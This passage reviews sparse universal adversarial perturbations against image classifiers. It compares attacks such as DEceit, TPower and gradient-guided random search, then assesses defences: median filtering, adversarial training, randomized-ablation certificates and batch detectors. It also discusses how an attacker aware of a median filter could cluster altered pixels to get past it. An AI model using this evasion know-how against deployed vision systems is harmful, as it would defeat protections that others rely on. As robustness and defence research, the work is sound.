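The singular-vector method was more effective when the fitting set was very small. With more images and a target fooling rate above 80%, the 2016 algorithm was more reliable and easier to use. It produced effective perturbations for all four networks, while the singular-vector method often needed extensive tuning and its results varied greatly between networks. Avdovic and Ulbrich's short summary does not name the networks or give individual fooling rates, so it indicates which method did better in each case but not by how much.

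A sample of 256 images may be close to the most favorable size for TPower, a sparse version of the singular-vector method. Kuvshinova and colleagues found that TPower's fooling rate levels off by about that number on the most vulnerable networks. A method with a lower fooling rate at 256 images could overtake TPower with more images, but a test at one sample size would not show this.

### DEceit's changing amplitude bound

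DEceit's amplitude bound falls as the number of changed pixels rises, so its results below 5,000 pixels mix the effects of pixel count and amplitude. Going from 10 pixels to 100, for example, raises the largest possible total change only from 3,840 levels to 9,000.

Each row of Ghosh and colleagues' results is still a valid measurement of one combination of pixel count and amplitude. It is also reasonable to compare networks within a row.

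The comparison with other dense methods is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues say they quote their competitors' results from the original papers. But they report a fooling rate of 77.74% for the 2016 algorithm on GoogLeNet, while the original paper reports 78.9%, and in a note under the table they mention computing fooling rates from pre-trained perturbations. They seem to have remeasured at least some of the results, which is better than quoting them because all methods are then tested on the same copy of the network.

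### Why TPower and DEceit cannot be ranked

Inception V3 is the only network for which both papers report results in their main tables, and even there, their closest settings differ in almost every respect.

| | TPower | DEceit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model | Gradients | Predicted labels |
| Images for fitting | 256, plus 5,000 for tuning | 20,000 |
| Implied image size | 299 by 299 | 224 by 224 |
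| Budget | 4,471, probably colour values | 5,000 pixels |
| Largest change | 255 levels | 10 levels |
| Result reported | Best setting | Median of 11 runs |
| Fooling rate | 85.04% | 59.55% |

Even if TPower's budget counts colour values, its perturbation could change the image by 1.14 million levels in total before clipping, compared with 150,000 for DEceit. The gap of 25 percentage points may come from this difference, the use of gradients or a better search. Ranking the methods would require running both on the same copy of a network with the same pixel count and amplitude bound.

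### Every universal perturbation is also an image-specific one

A universal claim can still be checked against a different kind of attack. Let $B$ be the set of perturbations that a budget allows, for example all those that change at most $k$ pixels by at most $\beta$ levels. Let $s_i(v) = 1$ if $v$ fools the network on image $i$, and 0 otherwise. For any universal perturbation $v^*$ in $B$ and any image $i$,

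$$s_i(v^*) \le \max_{v \in B} s_i(v),$$

because $v^*$ is one of the perturbations that an image-specific attacker may choose. Averaging over $n$ images gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(v^*) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{v \in B} s_i(v).$$

The left side is the success of the universal perturbation, and the right side is that of the best image-specific attack. The inequality holds for the fooling rate and, if both sides include only correctly classified images, for the attack success rate. It still holds with clipping, because clipping can only shrink or remove changes. It also holds if the image-specific attack has a larger budget, because every perturbation in $B$ remains available to that attack.

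If a universal attack appears to do better than an image-specific attack that has the same or a larger budget, either the image-specific attack missed perturbations that exist, or the two measurements differ in some way, such as the counting rule, the network or the images.

With the same images and the same limits on pixels and amplitude, the best image-specific attack must succeed at least as often as any universal perturbation. DEceit's results on Inception V3 are consistent with this. Its image-specific version fooled the network 46.12% of the time by changing one pixel, and its universal perturbation did so 44.23% of the time by changing ten, with the same amplitude bound. The best ten-pixel image-specific attack must do at least as well as the one-pixel version. However, Ghosh and colleagues measured the image-specific rate only on correctly classified images, so the two rates are not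 exactly comparable. The lower rate of Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack does not contradict the universal result, because that attack could change only one pixel.

The same argument gives a further reason to doubt the paper's PSNR figures. The ten-pixel perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled the network on 44.44% of images, and its reported PSNR of 68.99 dB implies an L2 norm of about 35. An image-specific attack that can change every pixel could use the same perturbation, so at least 44% of images must be vulnerable to a perturbation of that norm. Yet DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image norm, or roughly 95. A few very resistant images could raise this average, and DeepFool does not always find the shortest perturbation, but the distribution would still have to be strongly skewed for both results to hold. It seems more likely that the reported PSNR is wrong or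 understates the changes than that a ten-pixel universal perturbation is so small.

### Why the check needs a strong attack

No attack is guaranteed to find the best perturbation, so measured image-specific success is only a lower bound. If the attack is weak, this bound can be so low that a valid universal result seems impossible. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives an example for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where attacks could change 50 pixels to any colour. The network's robust accuracy, the share of all images it still classified correctly under attack, was 48.2% against Croce and Hein's L0 version of projected gradient descent and 2.6% against a stronger set of attacks.

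Robust accuracy equals $a(1-\text{ASR})$, where $a$ is the clean accuracy and ASR is the attack success rate. If the clean accuracy was about 76%, as is usual for this network, the weak attack succeeded 37% of the time and the strong set 97%. A universal perturbation with a success rate of 60% would exceed the first figure but be consistent with the second.

Zhong and colleagues introduced the stronger set of attacks, sparse-AutoAttack, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes as the current evaluation standard. It runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each, and tries each attack only on the images that the earlier ones could not break.

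Combining the attacks is useful because they fail on different networks. On a CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and colleagues had trained against Sparse-PGD, the better version of that attack left a robust accuracy of 81.7% with a budget of 20 pixels, while Sparse-RS left 61.8% and the full ensemble 61.7%. Gradients near the images were misleading, but Sparse-RS uses random search, which does not depend on them. With the same budget, the ensemble reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.9% to 0%.

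*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in one attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It starts with $k$ random pixels and repeats the following steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each unused pixel would help and how much each selected pixel contributes.
2. Draw some pixels to add and some to remove, favouring the most promising swaps without always taking the top-ranked ones.
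3. Set every colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 255, according to the sign of the gradient.
4. Run the classifier and keep the swap only if the correct class loses ground to its closest rival.
5. Avoid proposing the same pixels again until the attack accepts a swap, as long as enough others remain.

GRS uses the gradient to propose swaps and the model's actual output to decide which to accept. This helps guard against misleading gradients. When GRS accepted every swap, its failure rate on ImageNet with 50 pixels was 9.1 to 24.0 percentage points higher.

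The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the tests, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. XCiT is a transformer trained to resist small dense changes.

| Network | $k$ | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18 trained against Sparse-PGD, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
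| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| XCiT, ImageNet | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 main settings, and significantly stronger in eight. It needs computation equivalent to 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for sparse-AutoAttack. These results come from the paper that proposes GRS, so they need independent confirmation. On XCiT, counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds lowers robust accuracy to 23.4%, below the figure for either attack alone. Even the two attacks together do not give an upper limit on vulnerability.

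For a standard network, the check is informative only at small budgets. An image-specific attack that changes 100 pixels makes ResNet-50 misclassify nearly every image, so the check cannot rule out any success rate for a universal perturbation that changes 2,509. The limit is much tighter for ten pixels, or for networks trained to resist sparse attacks. Researchers can also guarantee that the combined result satisfies the inequality by including the universal perturbation among the image-specific attacks.

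### A protocol for sparse universal attacks

The simplest way to make a comparison fair is to change one thing at a time. Hu and colleagues did this by comparing their fixed X with freely chosen pixels, using the same network, images, loss, number of pixels and 100 optimisation steps for both. A comparison of universal attacks could do the same by giving every method the same images, amplitude bound and amount of tuning. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), which proposes a dense attack, also searched for the best settings of a rival method on four additional networks.

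All methods should count a pixel once if any channel changes, and papers should also report the number of changed colour values. Researchers would then plot success against $k$ at a fixed amplitude, once for a small bound and once for full-strength changes. One value of $k$ is not enough, because which of two attacks is stronger can depend on $k$. On the standard ResNet-50, Sparse-RS is stronger than Sparse-PGD with 20 pixels but weaker with 50.

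Every curve also needs a random-pixel control, a perturbation with the same $k$ and amplitude but random positions and signs. The difference between the two curves shows how much the search contributes. Shuffling the positions of a finished perturbation while keeping its colour changes would show how much the positions alone contribute. Ghosh and colleagues found that 200 random pixels did worse than ten optimised ones, which is good evidence that their search matters. TPower still lacks such a control.

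Repeated runs matter more than a larger test set. With 44,744 images, sampling error is at most about 0.24 percentage points, but two searches from different starting points may find perturbations of very different quality. Ghosh and colleagues reported the median of 11 runs, which limits the effect of a lucky run, but they did not report the spread. Researchers should report both the median and the spread, and draw new fitting images for some of the runs. They should also test several fitting-set sizes, such as 64, 256, 1,000 and 10,000 images, to find the size at which one method starts to outperform another.

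Success rates should be reported with a measure of how visible the perturbation is. PSNR is a poor measure of how visible isolated bright dots are, so a test with human viewers would be better, perhaps one that asks them to pick the altered image from a pair.

The choice of networks also needs updating. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* still uses AlexNet, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152 and GoogLeNet for its main tests because earlier work on such attacks did. Its four additional networks are also convolutional. Keeping one or two old networks allows comparison with earlier results. A current test would add recent transformers, the image encoders of vision-language models, and networks trained against sparse attacks, on which sparse-AutoAttack or GRS can set a meaningful limit on the universal result.

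## Defences against sparse universal perturbations

A defender can filter each image before classifying it, train the network to resist attacks, classify from random samples of pixels, or watch incoming images for signs of an attack. Researchers have tested only the filters against sparse universal perturbations. They tested the other defences on image-specific sparse attacks or on dense universal attacks, so we can only infer how well those defences would work against sparse universal perturbations.

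### Median filtering

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value in a small window around it. Suppose an attack has raised the centre of this 3 by 3 patch from 101 to 255:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 102 & 101 \\ 99 & 255 & 103 \\ 98 & 100 & 102 \end{pmatrix}$$

In order, the nine values are 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 102, 103 and 255. The fifth is 101, so the filter restores the original value. Averaging the nine values would give about 118 and would spread part of the change to the neighbouring pixels.

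The median filter fails when altered pixels cluster. In a 3 by 3 window, the median stays below 255 if four of the nine pixels are set to 255, but becomes 255 if five are. If an attack turns a 4 by 4 square white, a 3 by 3 filter removes only its four corners, a 5 by 5 filter leaves only the four central pixels, and a 7 by 7 filter removes the whole square.

Larger windows also remove more of the picture. A line one pixel wide, such as a whisker or a distant wire, fills only three of the nine values in a 3 by 3 window, so the filter erases it as if it were noise. A 7 by 7 filter erases lines up to three pixels wide.

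### Filters against DEceit and TPower

Ghosh and colleagues applied eight denoising treatments to images with DEceit's universal perturbations. The table gives the fooling rates on two networks for perturbations that change ten pixels by up to 128 levels or all pixels by up to 10 levels.

| Treatment | VGG16, 10 pixels | VGG16, all pixels | Inception V3, 10 pixels | Inception V3, all pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
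| None | 46.79% | 83.96% | 44.23% | 83.03% |
| Median filter | 37.16% | 77.95% | 37.55% | 77.22% |
| Total variation | 38.55% | 72.14% | 36.92% | 70.34% |
| Non-local means | 39.68% | 71.91% | 38.06% | 72.16% |
| Bilateral filter | 41.07% | 75.23% | 40.08% | 74.57% |
| JPEG, 75% | 41.12% | 70.52% | 40.64% | 70.52% |
| Wavelet | 41.23% | 76.88% | 39.14% | 75.21% |
| JPEG, 50% | 42.69% | 71.65% | 40.25% | 71.39% |
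| Gaussian blur | 44.35% | 76.87% | 41.69% | 74.97% |

Median filtering was the best treatment for ten changed pixels on VGG16 and second best on Inception V3. Gaussian blurring, which takes a weighted average, helped least on both. Median filtering was the weakest treatment against the dense perturbation, presumably because that perturbation changes every value in the window, including the median.

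A fooling rate of 37.16% after median filtering is surprisingly high. To set the median of a 3 by 3 window, at least five of the ten altered pixels would have to fall inside it. If the pixels are scattered, the filter should remove nearly all of the attack.

Kuvshinova and colleagues tested median filters of five sizes against TPower on three networks.

| Network | No filter | 3 by 3 | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 11 by 11 | 15 by 15 |
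| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.09% | 17.31% | 29.27% | 40.99% | 66.95% | 82.34% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.22% | 9.13% | 16.54% | 24.07% | 41.70% | 59.33% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.11% | 95.32% | 97.03% | 94.97% | 79.66% | 88.25% |

On the two EfficientNets, the smallest window roughly halved the fooling rate, but larger windows raised it well above the unfiltered rate. The rate rises more slowly on EfficientNetB3, possibly because it takes larger images, so a given window covers less of each image.

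The DenseNet161 result is harder to explain. Its best perturbation consists of single pixels, and if 5% of pixels were altered at random, only about one 3 by 3 window in 30,000 would contain five or more altered pixels. The filter should therefore have removed almost every dot, yet the fooling rate rose to 95.32%. The dots may be more clustered than in a random scatter, DenseNet161 may react unusually badly to filtering, or the measurement may be wrong. Running the filter on clean images would help distinguish these explanations.

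### Label changes caused by the filter

Filtered fooling rates can include label changes that have nothing to do with the attack. Let $M$ be the filter, and suppose the published rate compares the filtered, attacked image with the untouched one. Leaving out the clipping of pixel values, three rates are relevant:

$$R = \mathbb{P}\big(c(M(x+v)) \neq c(x)\big), \quad F = \mathbb{P}\big(c(M(x)) \neq c(x)\big), \quad A = \mathbb{P}\big(c(M(x+v)) \neq c(M(x))\big).$$

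$R$ is the published rate, $F$ is the share of labels that the filter changes on clean images, and $A$ is the attack's effect on a classifier that always filters its input. If an image counts towards $R$, it must also count towards $F$ or $A$, so

$$R \le F + A.$$

For VGG16, $R$ is 37.16%. If the median filter alone changed 30% of the labels, the attack could be responsible for as little as 7.16%. If the filter changed only 5%, the attack would be responsible for at least 32.16%.

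Neither paper reports $F$. Kuvshinova and colleagues blame the poor results of large windows on blurring, so they evidently think the filter itself caused some of the label changes they counted. Ghosh and colleagues compare the remaining fooling rates with the networks' ordinary error rates and conclude that the perturbations mostly withstand the defences. But an error rate on unfiltered images does not show how many labels the filter changes.

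### An attacker who knows about the filter

Neither group describes recomputing its perturbation against the filtered network, so the tests cover only an attacker who does not know about the filter. An attacker who knew about it might do considerably better.

DEceit could attack a network protected by a filter without modification. It uses only predicted labels, so the attacker could treat the filter and the network as a single black box and run the same search. With ten pixels to change, the search might place five or more of them together.

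TPower can already perturb squares instead of single pixels. On EfficientNetB0 without a filter, 4 by 4 squares fooled the network on 29.95% of images, against 37.09% for single pixels. If all the pixels in a square changed in the same direction, most of the square would survive a 3 by 3 median filter, so an attacker might regain much of the fooling rate lost to filtering. Squares that mix white and black pixels would survive less well, because the two extremes can balance and leave an original pixel value as the median. ViT resisted squares much better than single pixels, so filtering might protect it more, but nobody has reported testing this.

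Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest clipping the values inside each layer to limit the effect of extreme pixels, but they did not test this. The defender would have to estimate a suitable range for every layer. They consider attack detectors and robust normalisation more reliable than filtering, but impractical because both need extra training for each type of attack.

### Adversarial training against sparse attacks

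Adversarial training teaches the network to classify attacked images correctly. In its image-specific form, it solves

$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v_i \in B} \ell_i(w, v_i),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $B$ for the set of allowed perturbations. For each batch, an attack searches for a perturbation $v_i$ that maximises the loss on each image, and the network then adjusts its weights to reduce that loss. An attack with 20 steps makes every adjustment slow, so researchers would like to use a single step.

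Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, investigated why one-step adversarial training fails for sparse attacks. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD and tested it with sparse-AutoAttack, using a budget of 20 pixels. Training with 20 attack steps gave a robust accuracy of 36.2%, while training with one step gave 0%.

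The network trained with a one-step attack was robust only to that attack. Its accuracy under the attack was 90.4%, higher than its 77.5% accuracy on clean images. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, also occurs in dense adversarial training, where it usually results from a badly chosen perturbation size. In that case, shrinking the one-step perturbations can reveal images that the network misclassifies.

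Zhong and colleagues scaled sparse perturbations down to between 10% and 80% of full strength. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so rescaling exposed little of the network's weakness. The pixels chosen by the one-step attack also differed greatly from those that sparse-AutoAttack found. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack chooses the wrong positions, and the network never learns to resist changes at more damaging ones. Allowing 120 pixels instead of 20 during training covered more positions, but clean accuracy fell to 32.5% and robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

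A sparse attack also makes the training loss less smooth. A tiny change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one, so the gradient that guides training can jump. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the worst perturbations of an image for weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let $L$ be the loss under the worst perturbation. Under their smoothness assumptions, Zhong and colleagues prove that

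$$\|\nabla L(w_1) - \nabla L(w_2)\| \le a\|w_1-w_2\| + b\|v_1-v_2\| + 4c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants of the network. The first term vanishes as the weights approach each other, but the others need not. On a scale from 0 to 1, two versions of a CIFAR-10 image that each have 120 altered pixels can be 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance. With dense changes of at most 8 levels, the greatest distance is about 3.5.

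The inequality is only an upper limit, so it allows jumps but doesn't prove that they occur. However, measurements support the explanation. Zhong and colleagues found that the training loss curved more sharply for one-pixel perturbations than for L1, L2 or L∞ perturbations of the usual sizes.

### Smoothing the loss

Their remedy combines several existing techniques. Soft labels replace the target "100% cat" with a set of probabilities, which the method takes from the network's earlier predictions. A trade-off loss mixes the clean and attacked images,

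$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_i(w,0) + \alpha \max_{v_i \in B} \ell_i(w,v_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This reduces the last two terms of the inequality to $\alpha b\|v_1-v_2\| + 2(1+\alpha)c$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the loss smoother but puts less weight on resisting the attack. TRADES, an earlier training method, combines both ideas by using the network's prediction on the clean image as the target for the attacked one.

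The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one-step training, again with 20 pixels.

| Training method | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| Soft labels from earlier predictions | 29.3% |
| TRADES | 31.0% |
| TRADES and soft labels from earlier predictions | 61.4% |
| The same, with random noise added to training images | 63.0% |

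Soft labels helped much more than the trade-off loss alone. The full combination took 50 minutes to train, compared with five and a half hours for the 20-step version of TRADES, which had a robust accuracy of 61.7%. The combination was less accurate on clean images, at 82.5% compared with 89.8% for 20-step TRADES. Adding the same improvements to the 20-step version raised its robust accuracy to 65.5% and lowered its clean accuracy to 82.2%.

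Training on larger images takes far longer. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, plain 20-step training took 325 hours on one graphics card and reached 61.2% robust accuracy against changes to 200 pixels.

All of these attacks were image-specific, and Zhong and colleagues computed them separately for each trained network. An image-specific attacker can also use any universal perturbation, so if sparse-AutoAttack found every vulnerable image, a universal 20-pixel perturbation could fool the one-step network on at most 24% of the CIFAR-10 images it normally classifies correctly. The results provide little evidence about robustness at TPower's ImageNet budget of 2,509 values, which is far larger than the budgets tested.

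### Universal adversarial training

Resisting every image-specific attack is more than a defender needs if the only threat is a universal perturbation. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, therefore train against one shared perturbation:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|_p \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w,v).$$

Computing a new universal perturbation after every weight update would take too long. They keep one perturbation throughout training and, for each batch,

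1. add the current $v$ to the images and adjust the weights to reduce the loss;
2. average the loss gradients over the batch and move every entry of $v$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss;
3. project $v$ back onto the allowed set.

This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A variant that updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time adds almost no computation. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* reports that training on a fixed, precomputed perturbation brings only marginal gains, so it is important to keep the perturbation up to date.

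Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8 levels. They attacked the trained networks with newly computed universal perturbations, so the test was stricter than the filtering experiments.

| Training | Accuracy under universal attack | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| Image-specific, one step | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| Image-specific, many steps | 86.1% | 87.3% |
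| Universal | 91.8% | 93.5% |

Universal training protected the network better than image-specific training and reduced clean accuracy less. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found a similar trade-off, in which image-specific training was surprisingly effective against universal perturbations but reduced clean accuracy more than necessary.

Shafahi and colleagues formulate their defence for any $L_p$ norm for which projection is possible, but their experiments limited the $L_\infty$ norm. The perturbations were therefore dense, and the results do not show whether the defence would work under an $L_0$ limit.

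Adapting the method would take more than replacing the projection with hard thresholding. Step 2 moves every entry by the same amount, so all unused pixels would tie. Using the size of the gradient would break the ties, but once the support is full, it changes only when a new pixel's entry grows larger than an old one's. The network might learn to ignore just the current positions, much as one-step training failed to cover better positions. Random restarts or several perturbations with different supports might help, but neither has been tested.

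### Classifying from random pixels

The defences so far have been tested only by experiment, and a stronger attack could defeat them. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) provides a guarantee that holds for any attack that changes no more than a set number of pixels. The classifier predicts a label from $r$ randomly chosen pixels, with the rest erased. It repeats this with many random selections and returns the most common label.

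An attacker who changes a few pixels can influence only the votes in which at least one of those pixels appears. For an image with $d$ pixels, of which $k$ have changed, the probability of this is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-k}{r}}{\binom{d}{r}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that all $r$ kept pixels come from the $d-k$ unchanged ones. When they do, the clean and attacked images are identical after erasure and get the same vote, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than $\Delta$. If a label's share on the clean image exceeds $\frac{1}{2} + \Delta$, it keeps a majority after any change to $k$ pixels.

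Consider an image with ten pixels, of which the classifier keeps three. If the attacker changes one pixel, then

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{9}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = 1 - \frac{84}{120} = 0.3.$$

A label with 85% of the vote keeps at least 55%, so the prediction is safe. If the attacker changes two pixels, $\Delta$ is 0.53, and this rule cannot guarantee the label even with a unanimous vote.

In practice, the classifier estimates the vote from a limited number of random selections, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. The network also has to distinguish an erased pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi store each value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and an erased value as $(0,0)$.

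On MNIST, keeping 45 of the 784 pixels gave about 97% accuracy, and more than half of the test images had a guarantee against changes to any eight pixels. At eight pixels, $\Delta$ is 0.378, so the leading label needs about 88% of the vote. At 12 pixels, $\Delta$ exceeds one half, so no image can have a guarantee with this setting. Keeping only five pixels reduces $\Delta$, but accuracy fell to about 32%. On ImageNet, the median guarantee was 16 pixels.

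The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the pixels or their values, so it covers universal perturbations without any new experiment, even if the attacker knows the defence. For DEceit's ten pixels on ImageNet, the median guarantee implies that a perturbation can cause errors on at most about half of the images. This is a weak limit, since DEceit fooled undefended networks on only 44% to 47% of images. The actual success rate could be much lower, and counting the images with a guarantee for exactly ten pixels would give a tighter limit.

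The method cannot give a useful guarantee at TPower's budget. If 2,509 of 50,176 pixels change, $\Delta$ stays below one half only if the classifier keeps at most 13 scattered pixels, which is hardly enough to recognise one of 1,000 objects. If ten pixels change, the classifier could keep about 3,360 under the same condition.

### Detecting an attack in a batch of images

A detector raises an alarm without changing the images or the network. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using their features, which are the numbers in one of the classifier's last layers. It measures how widely the features spread across the batch and how they change when random noise is added to each image. It then shuffles the incoming and reference images many times to find how large a difference chance would produce, and sets the threshold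 so that about 5% of clean batches trigger a false alarm.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD with budgets from 10 to 100 pixels and reported essentially perfect detection. The perturbations were image-specific, and the evaluation batches contained only attacked images.

In their tests with dense attacks, USAD's detection rate depended strongly on the batch size and the share of images attacked. When 10% of the images had changes of up to 8 levels, USAD detected 65.0% of batches of 50 and 96.1% of batches of 1,000. When only 1% of the images were attacked, it flagged 6.7% of batches of 1,000, close to the false-alarm rate. When an attacker also tried to evade the detector, with changes of up to 4 levels, detection fell to 81.8% for batches of ten images but only to 99.8% for batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues do not report an evasion attack that limits the number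 of changed pixels.

USAD can also flag batches because of harmless changes in the images. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of clean test images, its two measures flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of batches when each was used alone.

A universal perturbation makes the same change to every image, so it could shift all the features in a similar direction without altering their spread or their response to noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, USAD, does not target such shifts. They suggest adding a measure of the average features, although this reduced detection of weak dense attacks in their tests.

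TPower at full strength sets the same colour values to 0 or 255 in every image, so a defender with a batch of attacked photographs could also look for positions where the same extreme value recurs and fill in those pixels from their neighbours. This could work even if the pixels form squares that a small median filter would miss. Image-specific attacks leave no such fixed pattern. The defence would need no gradients or retraining, but it would fail on the first few images and on attacks that use small changes.
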